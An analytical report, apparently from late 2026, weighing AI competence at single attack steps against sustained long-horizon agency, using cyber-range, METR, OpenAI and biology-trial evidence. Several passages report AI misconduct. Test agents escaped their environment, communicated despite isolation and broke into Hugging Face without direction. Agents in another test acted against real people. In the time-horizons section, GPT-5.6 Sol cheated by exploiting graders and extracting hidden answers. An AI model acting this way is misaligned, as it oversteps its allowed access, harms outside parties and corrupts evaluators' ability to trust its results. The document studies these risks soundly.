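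These doubling times mainly measure single-step competence. AISI's tasks are self-contained, and the longest would take an expert 12 hours. Only six would take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a strict limit on computation, so AISI can't use them to tell how quickly the model's success would decline on longer tasks. AISI had only two ranges in May, too few to measure a similar trend for whole attacks. We therefore can't calculate how far single-step competence is ahead by subtracting one growth rate from the other.

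### A hardened network

AISI published few range results over the summer and autumn, partly because it had stopped its most dangerous cyber tests. In August, it disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing.

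On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had completed Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

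| Range | Results published | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
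| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI told the agents only what to achieve. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, built their own tools and combined what they had learned from different systems. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. The attack included finding a new way past a defence, so an agent needed both depth and persistence to succeed.

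Results went from all failures to all successes within a few months, between the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer and GPT-6 Astra in September. Suppose the attack has 100 equally risky steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete the attack 5% of the time, so several failures in a row would be unsurprising. To have even a 78% chance of completing it, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.75% of the time, making one twelfth as many errors. Small errors may have become that much rarer, but it is at least as plausible that GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past one or two particular obstacles and the newer models could.

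GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An agent that works on one goal for nearly two days is clearly persistent, but the better agent took less time. Clock time is therefore a poor measure of persistence unless the task forces an agent to wait, such as for other people to act.

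A setup mistake made the test easier than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the agents could reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. The results are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do once it is partly inside a network than of whether it could get in.

### What the ranges leave out

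None of the AISI ranges had people defending the network. In The Last Ones, an agent could also set off any number of alarms without consequences. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, an agent that never made a mistake would still finish only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 2% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. A real agent could lower these risks by being careful, but it had no reason to be careful in these ranges.

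Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to investigate what it detected. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security quotes him as saying it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

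The ranges also don't require weeks of work. Zero Energy tests whether an agent can get through a difficult network that stays the same, not whether it could keep up an attack on water utilities for a month while defenders kept removing its access.

The gap between writing exploits and running a campaign therefore depends on how long the campaign must last. There was almost no gap for a 20-hour attack on an undefended network, because the model whose exploits Anthropic announced in April completed one that same month. For a weeks-long campaign against active defenders, the gap had reached eight months by December 2026, unless someone had already run such a campaign without reporting it.

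However, a faster agent might not need weeks. If it can do in 15 hours what a human team would do in a month, it may finish before the defenders have changed much. Long-horizon agency would then matter mainly for attacks on organisations that respond within hours.

### What happened outside the tests

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign. The consultancy Booz Allen describes it in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI, and says that AI can now carry out much of an intrusion with people intervening only at critical decision points. If those decisions included what to do after each stage, people were the ones pursuing the goal, and the AI could have done nearly all the work with only the ability to complete single steps.

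The campaign took place before the release of Opus 4.6, which itself almost never wrote an exploit on its own. AI was therefore doing most of the work in a real attack before Anthropic's models could reliably find new ways to break into systems. This is the opposite of the expected order, but the campaign is weak evidence of long-horizon agency because people made the key decisions.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody directed the intrusion, which OpenAI's technical report dates to July 11–13. Booz Allen says the AI discovered new vulnerabilities by itself, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that a combination of OpenAI's models gained access to Hugging Face's production database.

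METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence that the two abilities arrived close together. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's exploits, a group of agents found new flaws and spent about three days pursuing a goal against a real company, without a person telling them to. The agents could pass the goal to one another through shared messages, so the group could persist even if individual agents stopped. But three days is far short of a month, and we don't know how the group would have coped if defenders had kept removing its access. OpenAI did not work out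 until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

Criminals have mostly used AI to attack more targets, not to run longer campaigns. In November 2026, the FBI warned about an AI agent tool that attackers had used since August. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike said one group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, though each agent may have worked on its target for only a few hours.

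### Why the exploits did not cause a catastrophe

If attackers needed only a new exploit to cause a catastrophe, the thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview found should have been extremely dangerous. They were not, partly because Anthropic did not release the model to the public and, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, gave access only to a few major technology companies. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks than about its ability to find them.

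Fixing the flaws can't have made much difference at first, because software developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them by the time of the April announcement. Fixes also protect only those who install them. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for publicly known Linux flaws in a day or less, so an organisation that takes two weeks to install an update could give a similar model plenty of time to write an exploit. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours.

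Defenders have also used AI to find flaws before attackers do. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes used leading models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. That count doesn't show how many remain, and even if defenders fix 99% of the ways into a network, an attacker may still get in through one of the others.

The most important reason may be that a new exploit is rarely the decisive step. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organisations already had’* summarises the NCSC's report for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of valid accounts. If a capable group already has a 50% chance of getting into a network by such means, even a perfect exploit could at most double its chance of success. An exploit would help much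 more against a network that keeps such groups out, but that kind of network is also more likely to have people watching it.

Causing a disaster also takes more than breaking in. Someone who breaks into a water company still has to understand its equipment and defeat the backup systems, and must want to harm the public. Most criminals want money, and a disaster would make it harder to get by bringing in the police and the army.

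### Does that still hold in December 2026?

IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, some of which put services out of action. AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. This danger differs from that of an AI supplying the one step nobody else could.

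In late November, an attack took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The prime minister called it AI-enabled, but according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026), he didn't explain what the AI had done, and it was unclear whether it had helped human attackers or run the intrusion itself. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that pensions and benefits still arrived as normal and that there was no evidence attackers had obtained personal details.

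Failures that month at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority led some people to suspect a larger attack. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the failures to the tool in the FBI's warning. Officials had attributed several to technical problems, but the circumstances of others were still unclear.

Restricting access is becoming a less reliable protection. OpenAI rates both Astra models at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework, but it has released them more widely than Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The released models have safeguards, which were switched off for AISI's tests. These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, so they can't protect against an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

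AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the leading models in cyber skills, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025. Even if the gap were still that wide, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between March and July 2027. Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, according to Diario TI. AI companies will then no longer be able to keep the ability from attackers by refusing requests and closing accounts, and organisations will depend on fixing their systems and noticing intrusions quickly enough to stop them.

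## What does the record in biology show?

Advice on a failing laboratory procedure takes longer to check than a software exploit, and somebody has to carry it out by hand. By 2025, AI models outscored most experts on written questions about failing experiments. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than novices without it.

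### Written tests of troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) is the closest thing researchers have to a measure of whether a model can supply the decisive laboratory correction. Experts wrote its questions about practical problems in laboratory work on viruses. The version in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces an open-weight model, has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image.

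OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). This is a demanding comparison, because a virologist with years of experience in a speciality is the person a group would most want to consult about a failing experiment.

Even a model that ranks above almost every expert can get many answers wrong if the questions are hard enough. Someone following its advice in a laboratory might lose a week to each wrong answer.

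The written format also makes the problem easier. Whoever wrote the question knew what had gone wrong and included enough detail for a reader to work it out. A person whose experiment has just failed doesn't know which details matter, and may not have recorded the ones that do. The test also ends with the answer, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to make the correction, see whether it worked and ask again if it didn't.

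Newer tests come closer to real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes a test of whether a model can link a change in a real laboratory procedure to its result. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The data are private, which keeps the answers out of the models' training but stops outsiders from checking the scores.

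*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require both biology and programming, and finds that the leading models match or exceed human experts. So AI now performs at an expert level in the parts of laboratory work done on a computer, as well as in answering questions.

### Choosing the next experiment

Models do much worse when nobody has picked out the relevant facts for them. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They gave agents the records that existed at the time of each decision and asked what to do next. They graded the answers on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

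GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents' answers showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

The scores probably understate the agents' ability, because the researchers reworked any task that an AI system passed easily and because a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one. The results are also imprecise, since they come from 20 tasks with one run of each. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra is 34% to 48%.

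The effect of the hints matters more for this question than the exact scores. An experienced virologist who already suspects which stage is failing can supply a hint and might then get expert advice in a single episode. An agent running a project alone would have to decide what to do next hundreds of times without a hint. This difference makes it more likely that AI will master a single catastrophic step before it can pursue goals over weeks.

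### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI's advice helps people complete laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

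The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence that simulated part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try again as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

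Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

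Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

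The AI group got further before failing and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. On the first core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates is large enough to matter but could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

The participants kept the work going themselves, attending an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, and the AI only had to answer their questions. The trial therefore tested whether AI's competence at single steps could make up for a person's lack of skill, not whether AI could run the project.

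### How good advice can fail to help

AI helps novices far more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group across eight sets of tasks. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those figures give a ratio closer to 3.4, and novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

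The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. So even before any laboratory work began, the novices failed to use some of the models' ability, because they didn't ask the right questions or didn't recognise the right answers.

In the laboratory trial, advice depended even more on the person receiving it. Participants had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, decide whether to trust the reply, and follow it using unfamiliar equipment. Most of the virology questions in Reflection's version of the test include an image, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image during the trial. People who used AI more were no more likely to complete the first core task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

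The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for a task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before starting work at the bench. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, 29 of them also used the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

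That makes the success rate at the bench 41% for people with a correct plan, instead of the 21% the original count implied. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. The figure of 25 is probably an overestimate, since the people who chose a correct plan may also have been better at bench work.

Perfect advice on the plan would therefore have roughly doubled the number of successes. Planning was a serious obstacle for these novices but not a decisive step, because the work that followed also usually failed.

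Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Nobody yet knows how much larger, because even with a better plan, people who have never done lab work would still have to do it themselves.

### When AI directs and people carry out the work

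The results look different when skilled people follow a model's instructions. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* described an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a common, harmless laboratory procedure. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, which the model used to make its next proposals. They gave it no advice apart from answering questions about what a proposal meant.

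In OpenAI's tests, the best combination of changes produced 79 times as many verified correct products as the original procedure from the same amount of starting material. The scientists confirmed this in three independent repeats. OpenAI cautions that the gain is specific to its set-up, and it doesn't expect the most novel change to replace the standard method for most uses.

The procedure had two stages. GPT-5 proposed 44 variations on one stage over five rounds and improved it 2.6-fold. For the other stage, it made 13 suggestions in a single round, and the best produced a 36-fold improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from one set of suggestions made without feedback, which shows competence at a single step. The five rounds took one or two days each, so GPT-5 returned to the same goal over a week or more, but the software gave it the same instructions and the latest results every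 time.

The experiment is the best public evidence that a model can improve a laboratory stage when capable people do the rest. Fixing a failing stage is a different task. The original procedure in this experiment already worked, so nearly every attempt gave a number to improve on. If a procedure fails completely, twenty different changes may all produce nothing, leaving little evidence of which came closest to working. The 79-fold figure also comes from the best of 57 variations. When the scientists retested the eight most promising results from the first stage, many of the improvements shrank.

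A later project connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 experiments over six months and cut the cost of making a harmless protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People chose the goal and set the limits, GPT-5 designed the experiments, and the robots carried them out. The largest improvement came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data-analysis tools, but people improved some of the materials at the same time, so we can't tell how much of it was due to the model.

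Robots could eventually replace the human hands, but they don't yet match them. In the December experiment, a robot carried out one of GPT-5's modified procedures and got 89% of the relative improvement that people got, but only about a tenth of their total output. OpenAI suggests the robot needs to handle liquids more precisely and control temperature better.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

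Biosecurity researchers have argued for decades about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the need for tacit knowledge is the main barrier to biological weapons. People can buy the necessary technology because it also has peaceful uses, and she thinks analysts wrongly conclude from this that the weapons are easy to make. She bases her view on an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes.

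In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage such work, but not how often, since people who try and fail attract far less attention. He was also working with chemicals rather than living material.

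Revill and Jefferson take a position between these, arguing that information technology has already eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. The participants' preference for YouTube fits this view, because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like or how to hold an instrument, both of which are hard to explain in text.

The novice trial partly supports each side. At least 93% of each group failed to complete the core sequence, and 17 of the 29 people with a correct plan still failed at the bench. Both results favour Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. But 55% of the internet group completed the first core task, which specialists had expected to be difficult because it relies on skills people usually learn from a mentor. That favours Brent and McKelvey, although it is evidence about what people can teach themselves, not about AI.

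Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis also supports Brent and McKelvey, because it attributes to wrong advice some failures that others had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill. If wrong advice was the main problem, newer models may already have solved much of it. If people mainly lacked practice, better answers will help slowly, and coaching, video or robots may matter more.

The virology test can't settle the dispute because it can only measure the part of tacit knowledge that experts can put into words. Even if the model has learned everything that experts can describe, the person at the bench may still lack the skill to use it.

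### Novices are the wrong group to test

The trial's participants were weak at nearly every stage, so its result is poor evidence that AI would not help a trained group that is failing at only one decisive step.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism, arguing that help for experts matters more and will come first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. But trained people have less to gain where they already know the answer. AI would change what they can complete only if a lack of knowledge was what stopped them.

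AI seems to help even trained people less with laboratory work than with desk work. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with experiments, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. An average over everyday research may hide a few cases where one AI suggestion rescued a project, which are the cases that matter for a decisive step.

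A trial that gave trained biologists a failing but harmless procedure, with and without AI, would test the question directly. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, or a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Reflection tested its own model in a small trial with no laboratory work, and in November 2026 said laboratory trials were still in their early stages.

Such trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for a trial every six months and for pilot studies with experts. It also advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.

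## How long can AI systems pursue a goal today?

In late 2026, the best AI agents seem able to finish software tasks that would take a person about a week, as long as the goal is clear and a program can check the result. At OpenAI, agents fail at about two-thirds of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. When researchers gave agents six days for open research questions, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims on the first day. These results are compatible because the tasks differed in how well defined they were and how soon an agent could tell whether it was succeeding.

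### From four minutes to a working week

The best-known measurements of sustained work by AI are METR's time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists them up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure, and later added much longer tasks for its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal took that figure from another news outlet, The Information, and doesn't give the success rate.

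| Model | Announced | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week (success rate not given) |

Faisal also reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, 16 hours in April would become about 42 hours by September, close to a working week. So the last two rows are consistent, although 16 hours was only a lower limit.

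A doubling time of 3.6 months means that task lengths grow tenfold in a year. This is a little slower than METR's fastest estimate, made in January 2026, of a doubling every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. It is much faster than METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 of a doubling about every seven months, or just over threefold growth a year.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same method to a different set of tasks, all unusual machine learning problems. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of 24 minutes, six times METR's value, and Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's value. The horizon doubles about every five months. So a model's measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks, but horizons grow rapidly on both sets.

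METR's recent estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. According to Lee, METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

One reason is that few of the tasks were long enough. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could barely set an upper limit on the model's ability. Cotra adds that for the long tasks, METR more often had to guess how long people would take. The November update lets METR measure higher values, but the lengths of its new tasks are also estimates.

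Cheating causes a different kind of uncertainty about time horizons. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating.

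Cheating makes long-horizon agency harder to measure, because an agent that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do a long task. It is also some evidence of single-step competence, because the agent has found a way around a barrier, which is closer to what the criminal group wanted than completing a long task.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

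News reports differ on how the staff rated the designs, but in both accounts the best models were borderline at most. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if the staff thought some designs were just about good enough but had no use for them. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar.

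Models do poorly at scoring arguments even though it is a short task, so length can't explain the result. Scoring an argument and designing a test are both hard to train for because no program can quickly check the answer. An agent running a month-long campaign has to make many decisions of this kind, such as whether to abandon a target after a week without progress. If agents make these decisions badly because of poor judgement, researchers may be able to see improvement in short tests before anyone runs a month-long one.

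Outside testers rarely have a month for testing, so they usually can't watch an agent pursue one goal for that long. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, for example, it gave METR access to the model for ten working days. METR used five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check. Kinniment and colleagues also acknowledge in the title of their November update that the models' abilities "are getting harder to measure".

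### Two critics of METR's chart

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to METR's value for Mythos Preview, the writer Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate. He argues that the main problem with this kind of AI has been its unreliability, which a graph of 50% horizons doesn't address. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about 4 hours, according to Naam, and Marcus points out that there is even more room for improvement at a 95% success rate on METR's existing tasks.

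This objection weakens claims about long-horizon agency much more than claims about decisive steps. A campaign succeeds only if every stage works, while a group that needs one exploit can discard failed attempts.

Marcus also argues that the chart covers only software. He doubts that Mythos Preview can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He thinks much of the recent progress came from tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. The source of the progress matters for predicting whether it will continue, but it doesn't change what agents can do now, since an attacker would use the tools too.

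One of two further criticisms in Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its peers. If those people took twice as long as typical experts on tasks of every length, the correct horizons would be half as long. That would set the trend back by one doubling, or about four months, but the doubling time would not change. If they were slow mainly on long tasks, METR would also have overestimated how fast horizons are growing.

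Witkin's other criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. According to METR's own list of differences from real work, which he quotes, the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require an agent to economise on a limited resource. Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and that the goal may change along the way.

Nearly everything on that list makes METR's tasks easier than the month-long attack on the water utilities, but building an exploit on a private copy of the target is much more like a METR task. The criticism that METR's tasks are unrealistic is therefore a reason to expect AI to master the decisive step before it can run the whole campaign, at least in computer security.

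An agent that can't finish a clear and forgiving eight-hour task is unlikely to manage a harsher one of the same kind, so METR's benchmark results are useful as a rough upper limit on what agents can do alone in worse conditions. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or become dangerous.

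### Half-day tasks at OpenAI

The best public evidence about real work comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

The results behind the averages vary widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

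| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

Agents did best at monitoring training runs, even though training a large model can take weeks and the agent may have to run for a long time. Monitoring mostly means repeating the same check and noticing when something looks wrong, and the agent rarely has to revise a plan. Launching a run takes much less time but gives an agent more ways to go wrong.

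TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories of task: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that agents need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. An agent running a project alone would have to find those mistakes itself or build on them.

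Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may have changed between March and October. They may have learned which tasks agents were good at, in which case part of the improvement is due to better delegation. They may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would mean the figures understate the progress. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of tasks may explain part of the increase but can't say how much.

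Agents can still be very useful with a success rate below one half. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked researchers to choose between help from the company's newest internal model and help from a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. They chose the newest model by 27 votes to 1. A researcher can give a task to several agents, ignore the bad results and step in when one gets stuck, so an agent doesn't need to be reliable to save time.

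### Sixteen minutes or a week?

Much of the difference between estimates of how long AI agents can work is due to the required success rate. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI have a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, far below METR's estimate of a working week. In OpenAI's own report, agents complete tasks that take two to four hours, but they succeed on just under half of them.

METR's logistic curve can be fitted to OpenAI's two October success rates by placing each at the midpoint of its time range on a logarithmic scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The fitted curve gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 2.2 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes. OpenAI's success rates and Naam's estimate can therefore both be true of the same agents, though the exact match is partly luck because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment.

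The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Someone who looked at 50% horizons in the same data could reasonably conclude that progress was fast.

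The 80% values are sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because they lie far below the shortest tasks measured, which take two hours. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, and it would have almost doubled instead of growing slowly. OpenAI's success rates for shorter tasks would be better evidence than a curve extended down from longer ones.

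The October figures also suggest that length wasn't the main reason agents failed. If an agent's chance of failing were the same in each hour of work, one that completed 46% of tasks would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46²), but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. Success depended far more on whether the task was monitoring a training run or writing code to serve a model than on whether it took three hours or six.

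At a 50% success rate, agents in METR's tests complete tasks that take people a working week, about 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. Even if experts worked ten times as fast as the people METR timed, the tasks in METR's tests would still be almost twice as long. Vague requests and broken tools could explain the remaining gap, as could different definitions of success. METR requires a result that passes its checks, while OpenAI's researchers want one they can use without stepping in.

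METR's figures are better for comparing models, because each model attempts the same tasks, while OpenAI's give a better estimate of how often an agent can complete ordinary work unsupervised. An instruction to shut down a country's water utilities is vaguer than most requests from OpenAI's researchers, so even OpenAI's success rates may overstate how often agents would succeed at such an attack.

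Google's data show even less about how fast the agents are improving, because Naam's estimate of a nine-minute 80% horizon there comes from a single period. Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest, hasn't published comparable detail.

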